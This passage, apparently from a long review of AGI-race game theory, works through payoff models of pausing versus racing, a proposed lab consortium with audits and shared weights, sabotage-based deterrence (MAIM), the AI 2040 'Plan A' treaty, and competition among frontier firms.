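The bracket contains the 85 percent chance that its victory is safe, worth 1, and the 15 percent chance that its victory is catastrophic, worth −C. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 0.5 ≥ 0.695 − 0.123C, which means that C must be at least 1.59. Since losing is worth 0, the drop from losing to catastrophe must be at least about 1.6 times the drop from winning to losing.

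If its rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning and still suffers if the rival causes a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.182 − 0.123C if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races, where C is the harm from a catastrophe. Pausing is the better choice only if C exceeds 8.86, calculated from the unrounded payoffs.

Two equal states therefore both race when C is below 1.59 and both pause when it is above 8.86. Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. If C is 3, for example, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to do so.

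A fourth case appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only the laggard races, its chance rises from 12 to 38 percent. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the laggard does better to race even if the leader pauses. The leader does better to pause even if the laggard races, because racing would improve its chance of winning too little to justify the added danger.

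| Cost of lost control | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust decides | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Trust decides | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The second row gives some support to advocates of racing. If the United States is the leader and pauses, China may race because it is behind. The American pause would still be rational, since the United States would keep a 62 percent chance of winning, but it would not stop the race.

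Restraint is easier when winning matters less (lower W) or success is harder to predict (higher σ). For equal states, the lower threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.81 if W drops from 1 to 0.7, and to 0.76 if W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that how bad the disaster would be does not affect when a state deploys AGI, because in that model waiting does not make a disaster less likely.

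### What a state fears most

The result depends heavily on how bad a state considers defeat compared with catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. If a government considers subjugation as bad as extinction, its C is 0, so it races.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states rank these two outcomes together as the worst possible, yet they conclude that restraint is rational because nobody builds superintelligence under their proposed agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, somebody still wins after a mutual pause, and when W is 1 a state expects only 0.5 because its rival will come to dominate it half the time. If an agreement instead preserved the present balance of power and a state valued this at 0.7, the state would keep the agreement as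 long as its rival did, because racing alone brings at most 0.695, even when C is 0. A lasting ban can therefore suit a state that would cheat on a temporary pause. But it may be harder to maintain, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15 percent risk on surveys of experts. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. These answers concern AI development in general, whereas the risk in the model should be the extra danger from racing compared with pausing. The model also assumes that a pause removes all of that extra danger.

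A lower figure makes restraint harder. In the model, this figure also determines how much speed a racer gains. At 5 percent, the threshold for pausing alongside an equal rival rises from 1.59 to 2.93. It would rise to 6.77 if racing still raised the chance of winning to 82 percent.

### Is perceived risk rising?

Governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, so a mutual pause may be closer than most people assume. They cite an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and drew over 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and several chief executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In polls that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans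 thought AI posed risks to humanity.

Governments acted too. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This is good evidence that concern spread in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about the leaders who would have to agree to a pause. Single polls cannot show a trend, and public worry is not a measure of how a president weighs catastrophe against defeat. The declaration and the new institutes also required little sacrifice from governments compared with halting development.

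American policy has since moved the other way. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Rendall and colleagues report that job cuts in early 2025 removed most federal employees working on AI, including AI safety. In September 2026, while leading developers were asking for a slower pace, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues offer almost no evidence about how Chinese leaders see the danger, though a mutual pause depends as much on them as on American leaders.

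### Making restraint credible

Even two frightened governments would need reasons to believe each other. Patell and Guest study a possible US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They identify two reasons a rival might doubt it. Breaking the promise might seriously harm the United States today but do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and because the prospect of overwhelming power may tempt the current ones.

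Private companies complicate restraint between states because a rival may regard their work as the state's. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. To reassure China, the American government might have to answer for companies it does not direct.

These obstacles are greatest when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. In practice a rival will doubt both, so Patell and Guest think that partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. The promise also only has to last until the rival catches up or the balance of power changes in some other way.

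Another difficulty, which Pimpale raises, is that a leading country has no reason to sign a treaty that benefits only the laggard. That is true if the treaty merely protects the laggard from domination. But a leader that also fears losing control of its own system gains from the treaty too. In the example above, a leader with a lead of 0.2 pauses once C exceeds 1.35.

Some steps require little trust. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while still competing with it in almost everything else.

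## The case for a consortium with shared research, audits and sanctions

Young proposes a consortium of labs and governments that would pool research and trained models, not only safety devices, and audit its members. Young wants it in place early because the fight for control of AGI could cause a disaster before AGI exists. Rendall and colleagues describe how this might happen between states. A race speeds up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to AI. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments could go to war, each expecting to win.

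The case for joining rests on what Young calls network effects in safety. Young argues that safety research becomes more valuable as more developers share it, just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. Each new member would then make membership more attractive to the next, until developers would lose more than they gained from secrecy.

### Young's model

The players are states and private labs. Each has computing power c, and a level of expertise e and a tolerance for risk that both range from 0 to 1. In every period, a player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, what fraction r of its computing power to devote to AGI, and whether to share its information (s = 1) or keep it secret (s = 0).

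A player's capability, T, grows each period by

α × r × c × e × (1 + γs).

If α is 0.9 and γ is 0.5, a player with 10 units of computing power, full expertise and full commitment gains 9 units of capability when it keeps secrets and 13.5 when it shares. The pool of shared knowledge, K, grows by β times the total capability of the players who share.

Random audits check for cheating, and an audit of a defector catches it with probability 0.8. Players who pass have verified status (V = 1). Their combined capability, S, represents the consortium's power to enforce its rules. A player's payoff in each period is

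λT + μK + φsK + σS − ξ × (rivals' total capability) − ηr² − θ(1 − V).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λT | Gains from the player's own capability |
| μK | Gains from shared knowledge |
| φsK | A small bonus from that knowledge for players who share |
| σS | Security from collective enforcement |
| −ξ × rivals' capability | Fear of rivals |
| −ηr² | Cost of research, which rises faster than effort |
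| −θ(1 − V) | Cost of lacking verified status |

Players add up their payoffs over time, and δ again measures their patience.

### A window for fear

Young's main theorem gives three conditions under which everyone can cooperate and share in every period:

- β > γ + ξ/μ, so that shared knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh the fear of rivals.
- θ ≤ μβ/δ, so that verification is affordable.
- ξ ≥ λα/δ, so that punishment is severe enough to deter cheating.

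The first and last conditions confine ξ to a window:

λα/δ ≤ ξ < μ(β − γ).

Suppose λ is 1, α and δ are 0.9, μ is 2, β is 1.5 and γ is 0.5. The lower limit is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the upper limit is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, so a ξ of 1.5 satisfies both conditions. If ξ is 0.5, the punishment is too weak, and if ξ is 2.5, the players fear each other too much to benefit from sharing. If the value of shared knowledge, μ, were halved to 1, both limits would be 1 and no value of ξ would work.

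The window exists only because ξ measures both fear of rivals in the payoff function and the severity of punishment in the theorem. Players feel that fear whether or not anyone has cheated. A consortium could presumably set its penalties without changing how much its members fear each other.

### Problems with the theorem

None of the equations for capability, knowledge, audits or payoffs includes a player's risk tolerance or its choice to cooperate or defect. A defector that shares and invests as much as a cooperator therefore has the same chance of gaining verified status and gets the same payoff.

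Players in the model have no reason to avoid sharing. A player who shares becomes more capable, enlarges the pool and collects the bonus, while its rivals' capability stays the same, so it would share even without audits or sanctions. The simplified payoffs in Young's proof have the same problem. Cooperation yields μβ (3 in the example) and defection yields λα (0.9). The theorem's conditions guarantee that cooperation yields more, so they exclude the prisoner's dilemma that the consortium is supposed to solve.

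Developers have reasons for secrecy. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab whose warning about a dangerous capability also reveals its progress, which may lead a rival to invest sooner. In the model, more advanced labs withhold warnings more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up. Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the lab's only reason for giving them is to prevent a shared accident.

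The network effect is also small. Suppose two players each have a capability of 10. A player that shares adds 15 to the pool and gains 30 from this in each later period, whether or not the other shares. If the other also shares, the pool grows by another 15, but this raises the bonus for sharing by only 1.5 when φ is 0.1, the value Young suggests.

The payoff function has no term for catastrophe. The theorem also puts no limit on r, so members who share everything and develop AGI as fast as they can count as cooperating. The theorem therefore cannot show that a consortium would reduce path risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes a mechanism that the theorem lacks, in which safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard rate. Slower development gives this knowledge more time to grow, though it also prolongs exposure to each level of danger.

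Even with such a term, pooled safety research might improve safety less than members hope. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing labs respond to more productive safety work by speeding up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety.

Another flaw in Young's proof is easier to repair. The proof relies on a folk theorem for games in which everyone sees every move, but the audits miss a fifth of the cheats they examine. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, an honest player gets 6 a round, while a cheat gets 7 a round until detected and 5 from then on. If the chance of detection in each round is q, honesty is the better strategy when δ is at least 1/(1 + q). If the consortium audits every member each round, q is 0.8, and the required δ is 0.56 rather than the 0.5 needed with perfect detection. Auditing only a quarter of members each round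 lowers q to 0.2 and raises the required δ to 0.83, so missing a fifth of cheats matters much less than leaving most members unaudited.

According to Young's second theorem, the probability of defection is at most 1/(1 + pξτ), where p is the frequency of audits and τ is the time until the next agreed milestone in AGI development. Young explains why each factor should discourage cheating but does not derive the formula. The limit also depends on the arbitrary units used to measure payoffs. With p at 0.5, τ at 4 and ξ at 1.5, the limit is 25 percent. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes no player's decisions, but it raises ξ to 15 and lowers the limit to about 3 percent.

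### How the consortium would work

The proposal can be judged separately from the equations. Its three mechanisms are pre-registration, shared model weights and automatic sanctions.

Under pre-registration, a developer fixes its model's design, range of sizes and computing budget before a major training run. It then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the plan but exposes any later change to it. After the run, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it kept to the plan. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

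Such proofs are not yet practical for training large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls them "prohibitively expensive" and mentions an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. Its method tests the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses test material, and the developer proves how well the model performs on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. But the auditor must know the model's architecture, which Young hoped developers could keep secret, and the proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

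*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and argues that detecting a forbidden run after someone has copied the model gives no warning. Earlier checks would require access to chip inventories, network traffic and the training work, all of which could expose commercial and military secrets. Governments would restrict access for fear of spying, and their rivals, still in doubt, would demand more. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

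The second mechanism is a shared pool of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it. Young suggests that core members might need a fifth of a leading lab's computing power and 80 percent of the best performance on standard benchmarks. They would share all their weights and get full voting rights and immediate access to everyone else's weights. Developers who met only one requirement would get delayed access and limited votes, and others could join as observers.

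Finally, an automatic system would compare each member's computing use and training progress with its registered plan. Minor deviations would lead to warnings. A member that committed a serious violation would lose its access to the pool, some of its computing resources and its membership, all within 72 hours. But the 72 hours would start only once the consortium had verified the violation. If the consortium relied on auditing a quarter of its members each month, a cheating member would have a 26 percent chance of going undetected for six months.

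Automatic penalties also mean that false alarms harm honest members. If each audit had a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest member, 20 audits would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Young would let suspended members earn reinstatement, which limits the harm.

### Would it slow the race?

The RAND model offers a better argument for pooling. In it, theft of the leader's system could cut the edge gained by racing from 16 to 4, and sharing weights voluntarily would do the same. If a disaster meant a loss of 10, this smaller edge would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and a country should pace if it thought its rival was at least 40 percent likely to pace too.

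The consortium works only while its most advanced member keeps sharing. That member contributes the most to the pool and learns the least from it. As it gets close to AGI, it is more tempted to leave, and the threat of expulsion deters it less because losing access to future research matters less.

Pooling also spreads dangerous capability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) doubts that a joint frontier project could both develop technology powerful enough to improve international stability and control its spread. Expelling a member would not recover weights it had already copied. More copies mean more chances for theft. If each of ten members had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 18 percent. The membership tiers could encourage racing, since a developer gains full access by catching up with the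 leaders.

Outsiders are a further problem. Young concedes that a developer could train a small "seed" model below the detection threshold and then expand it rapidly. The verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) are for projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, and would not necessarily detect smaller ones. Young also recognises that American and Chinese blocs might form separate consortia. Each might then pool research to beat the other.

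### Who would enforce the sanctions?

A consortium can cut off access to its own pool, but it needs outside help to restrict the computing power of a government or a lab with its own data centres. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of even mandatory lists of data-centre hardware as low, because no central body has the authority to demand them.

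The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows that sanctions can return automatically, without the Security Council agreeing to impose them, but that governments still have to carry them out. A report of a serious breach gave the Council 30 days to vote to continue sanctions relief, and without such a vote the old sanctions returned (UN News, 2025). In September 2025 only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the relief, so it ended. Britain, France and Germany still had to urge other countries to apply the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

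### Nuclear inspectors and shared laboratories

Young models the audits on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. One of the agency's safeguards rules closely resembles pre-registration, since it requires a state to provide preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Young's detection rate of 80 percent is also close to the agency's "high" level for planning checks on nuclear material, which its 2001 glossary gives as 90 percent, though the "low" level is only 20 percent. However, these levels are targets for sampling, and inspectors have no measure of AI capability comparable to weighing uranium.

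Nuclear inspection has worked well where inspectors have broad powers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems, although weaker earlier ones missed some serious violations. The IAEA expanded its methods in the 1990s after undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in states that already had comprehensive inspection agreements. Checking declared sites had not been enough, and an AI consortium that checked only registered training runs could likewise miss unregistered ones.

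Inspectors also need the state's consent. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had still not let inspectors see it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also had not let them return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for.

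Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, favours an agency like the IAEA for AI but points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone disputed the inspectors' main findings. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a nuclear weapon, which left time to negotiate, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or less.

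Young's model for shared research is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member countries pool money for equipment at a single site. Young's consortium would instead ask developers to keep running their own programmes while giving their most valuable products to competitors. CERN's members do not hand over the results of competing national projects, and particle physics offers no prize comparable to AGI.

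*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a project closer to CERN, in which leading experts would work together on AI safety. They would have their own computing power and would get access to models by agreement with developers. Members would not have to share their model weights with one another, but the project would have less to withhold from a developer that broke the rules.

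## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

A consortium needs someone to enforce its rules, but advocates of deterrence think rival states can police each other without a treaty, by threatening to disable any AI project that might let its owner dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

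### How the threat is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation in which states first spy on a rival's project, then move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. If those fail, states might physically strike data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Proponents consider the threat credible because a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival whether the rival lost control of it, putting everyone at risk, or kept control and could dominate everyone else. On a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks added that a breakthrough in missile defence could undo nuclear deterrence, so even a nuclear power would have reason to act. States could also carry out the threat, since large AI projects depend on expensive, exposed facilities. Moving these underground would add years to construction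 and still leave them open to other kinds of sabotage.

The threat can deter only if each side knows that the other is ready to act and what would provoke it. Each must also see enough of the other's work to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

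The threat of sabotage can deter a country from racing even when the sabotage might fail. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a disaster cost of 10, a country gets 60 if both countries pace and 66 if it races alone. Suppose its rival disables a racing project with probability m, which leaves the racer with 34, the payoff for pacing alone. The expected payoff from racing against a rival that paces is then 66 − 32m. This falls below 60 once m exceeds about 0.19, so a one-in-five chance of sabotage is enough to make pacing the better choice.

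This works only if pacing keeps a country safe from attack. If the rival is just as likely to sabotage a project that paces as one that races, pacing is worth 60 − 26m, and racing is again the better choice unless sabotage is certain.

### When sabotage pays in any case

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race in which restraint gives no such protection. The United States and China first play a single round. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each country sabotages the other. These illustrative payoffs, with the American one first, have the same structure:

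| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **US sabotages** | 9, 3 | 5, 5 |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of sabotage to prevent both the bid for dominance and the sabotage itself. In Root's first game, sabotage still happens, because each country gains by holding its rival back even when the rival has done nothing threatening.

Root then adds three complications that each make the rivalry worse. One is that an AGI breakthrough might bring "wonder weapons", or destabilising arms. Suppose each country sees a 10 percent chance that its rival, if left alone, will develop such a weapon, and would lose 30 if that happened. Sabotage removes this expected loss of 3, so the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival rises from 1 to 4.

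Repetition also complicates deterrence in an AI race, even though repeated play can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. This is probably because advantages accumulate. A country whose project suffers a setback this year starts next year weaker and less able to punish the offender, so the threat of future punishment deters less.

The last is the option of a preemptive strike. If whoever strikes first can cripple the other's ability to respond, Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack applies to attacks on data centres too.

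Cooperation becomes possible again when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to more countries. Suppose that, in the table above, sabotage by either country ends their joint safety controls and exposes both to a 2 percent yearly chance of a disaster that reduces each country's payoff by 10. The expected loss from one year of exposure is 0.2, which is less than the gain of 1 from sabotage. Over ten years, the chance of disaster reaches 18 percent and the expected loss reaches 1.8, so each country prefers to cooperate if the other does.

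Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, and a country should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 71 percent likely to do the same. Wonder weapons make cooperation harder, because it is then stable only if the expected loss from disaster exceeds 4. Shared danger therefore leads the countries to cooperate only if it grows faster than their fear of each other.

### Attacking before a deadline

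MAIM relies mainly on prevention, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than on preemption, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to act before the leader is too far ahead to stop.

A simple game shows why the timing is dangerous. The weaker country can attack the leader's project until a deadline, after which the leader will dominate it. The weaker country would lose 40 in a war, 100 if dominated, and nothing in a settlement. Each month before the deadline, there is a 10 percent chance that the two sides settle.

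If the weaker country knows that the deadline is month 12, it waits until then, because each month brings another 10 percent chance of a settlement. It attacks only if all 12 months of talks fail, which has a probability of 0.9¹², or 28 percent.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to be month 6 or month 18, and the weaker country cannot tell which. The average is still 12 months. If the country plans to attack at month 6, its expected loss is 0.53 × 40, or about 21. If it plans to wait until month 18, its expected loss is about 30, because there is a 50% chance that the deadline will have passed at month 6. It therefore attacks at month 6 unless talks have succeeded by then, and the chance of war almost doubles.

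| What the weaker country knows | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| The deadline is month 12 | 28% |
| The deadline is month 6 or 18, and it can find out which | 34% |
| The deadline is month 6 or 18, and it cannot find out which | 53% |

Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the date. The result also depends on how much worse domination is than war. If the loss from domination were below about 69, the weaker country would accept the risk and wait until month 18, and the chance of war would fall to about 8 percent. Uncertainty therefore leads to war when the weaker country dreads domination, and Hendrycks and colleagues assume that it does.

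The leader can reason the same way. If it expects an attack at month 6, it may strike the attacker's forces in month 5, or deploy an unfinished system for protection. This is a clear example of path risk, since the war could happen even if AGI were impossible, as long as the weaker country believed it would soon lose its chance to act.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. Like other sceptics, Wildeford argues that model theft and surviving nuclear forces could protect a country that had fallen behind. If its leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to attack.

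### Red lines, hidden projects and retaliation

In the nuclear case, states know what they are trying to deter, and radar can detect a missile launch. A bid for AI dominance has no comparable signal. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that hidden progress and unclear triggers make MAIM much harder to operate than its proponents acknowledge.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 percent of the real bids but also 10 percent of the other projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the lower steps of their ladder make mistakes less harmful, and that inspections would make mistakes less common. But inspections require some of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

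A state could also hide its project, spread it over many sites or defend it better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. They also doubt that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, though it might delay the most advanced systems. They take it seriously mainly as an emergency measure, for when a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close and a state has few other options.

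The risk of retaliation is a more basic problem. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues put it low on the escalation ladder, but it may also achieve less. A state can credibly threaten a minor attack that its rival will recover from, but a threat to bomb dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country would be much harder to believe.

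This is also where MAIM differs most from MAD. As Wildeford explains, MAD is stable because a country that suffers a nuclear attack is very likely to strike back. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, at a rival that has not attacked anyone, and hope that the rival does not retaliate. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear war therefore protects the country that is racing, because it discourages other states from sabotaging it.

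Some critics at RAND would rather reduce the damage a race can do than threaten to stop it. Mazarr favours mutual restraint and greater resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. This strategy could make war less likely, even though it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. In the timing game, a country that expected to survive in second place would rate the harm of domination below 69 and wait.

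### An agreement backed by threats

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the non-profit AI Futures Project, combines the threat of sabotage with a treaty. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's researchers believe that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the scenario's "Plan A", the two countries declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and make developers publish their research.

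Each country also gains the power to disable the data centres that the other builds after the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained this "mutually assured compute destruction" in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips might need regular permission from the rival country to keep working, or each country might build its new data centres abroad, within the other's reach. He suggested Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones. Destroying them there would be less likely to kill people or start a world war than a missile strike near Washington. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would still expect to lose its own, and Kokotajlo hopes this would stop either country from doing it over something like a tariff.

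The plan needs this threat because chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown. A country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 if the deal collapsed. Destroying the new data centres would put both countries back roughly where they started.

Plan A deals with some of the objections to MAIM. Published research makes violations easier to see, and the location of the data centres makes escalation less likely. As for hidden projects, Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small secret project could succeed in two years should expect today's huge data centres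 to succeed in months, and so should worry even more about having no agreement.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* finds the threat less convincing. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Other countries would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centres in even less time, and the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before the attack.

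Forethought worries most that a government would not carry out the threat. Suppose China catches the United States cheating, but can destroy the American data centres only by losing its own. If China counts that as a loss of 30, and an American victory or an AI takeover as a loss of 100, it should act only if this lowers the chance of such an outcome by more than 30 percentage points. If its economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the first loss rose to 60, the required reduction would double. As chips accumulated, the threat would therefore become more necessary but less credible. Carrying it out would also leave China further behind the United States. By Forethought's figures for 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards, because the older chips that both sides keep in storage are mostly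 American.

One remedy Forethought considers is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck much of both economies with no human able to stop it. Forethought leans towards limiting the supply of chips instead and letting software advance slowly, which would leave less computing power for a cheat to exploit.

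*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban a risky technique. A country might also use its power for other purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better system for making decisions, but that even this loose arrangement would be significantly better than no deal. That is true only if the deal lasts, or if the threat is carried out when the deal fails. Otherwise the race would resume with far more computing power.

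## The case that competition between firms drives the race

Companies do most of the work of building AGI, so some economists treat the frontier labs as the players who matter, even though governments can sign treaties or threaten each other's data centres. On this view, the danger depends on how many labs there are, what resources they have and how much more the first lab to build AGI earns than the rest.

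The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two reasons why a company might spend too little on safety. Much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, so the company saves little by preventing it. A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. Only the second reason depends on competition, since even a monopolist could neglect safety if outsiders bear the harm.

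### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes AGI less likely to end in disaster but delays it. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

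A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. N firms have equal resources, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. A winner that spent everything on speed would have a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one that spent half would have a 12.5 percent chance. Winning safely is worth 100, and a disaster costs every firm 300. If one firm spends a fraction x of its resources on speed and each of its rivals spends s, the firm's expected payoff is

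[x(100 − 100x) − 75(N − 1)s²] / [x + (N − 1)s].

The first term in the top line covers the firm's own victory, and the second covers disasters that its rivals cause. When every firm spends 4(N − 1)/(5N − 1) on speed, no firm gains by changing its own spending.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 11% | 11 |
| 3 | 57% | 14% | −14 |
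| 4 | 63% | 16% | −26 |
| 10 | 73% | 18% | −47 |

A firm's safety work protects it only if that firm wins. With ten firms, nine-tenths of the danger comes from rivals, so each firm has less reason to be careful. Each firm is also less likely to win the prize. With three or more firms, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI but keeps racing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In their model, each firm chooses only once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other and find that they may pace themselves if the danger is high enough.

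### Racing at a loss

Racing to build AGI can be rational even when its expected value is negative, because staying out while a rival builds it can be worse. Suppose that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 300, and is otherwise worth 100 to the firm that builds it. A firm that builds AGI alone expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If it stays out while a rival builds, it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize and expects −90. If both build and are equally likely to win, each expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −55.

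| One firm's payoff | Rival stays out | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays out** | 0 | −90 |
| **Builds** | −20 | −55 |

If the rival builds, the firm should build too, because it then loses 55 instead of 90. The expected loss of 90 from a disaster doesn't affect the decision, because the firm faces it either way. The same is true of the shared loss in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and, once a rival races, in the RAND model. Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development.

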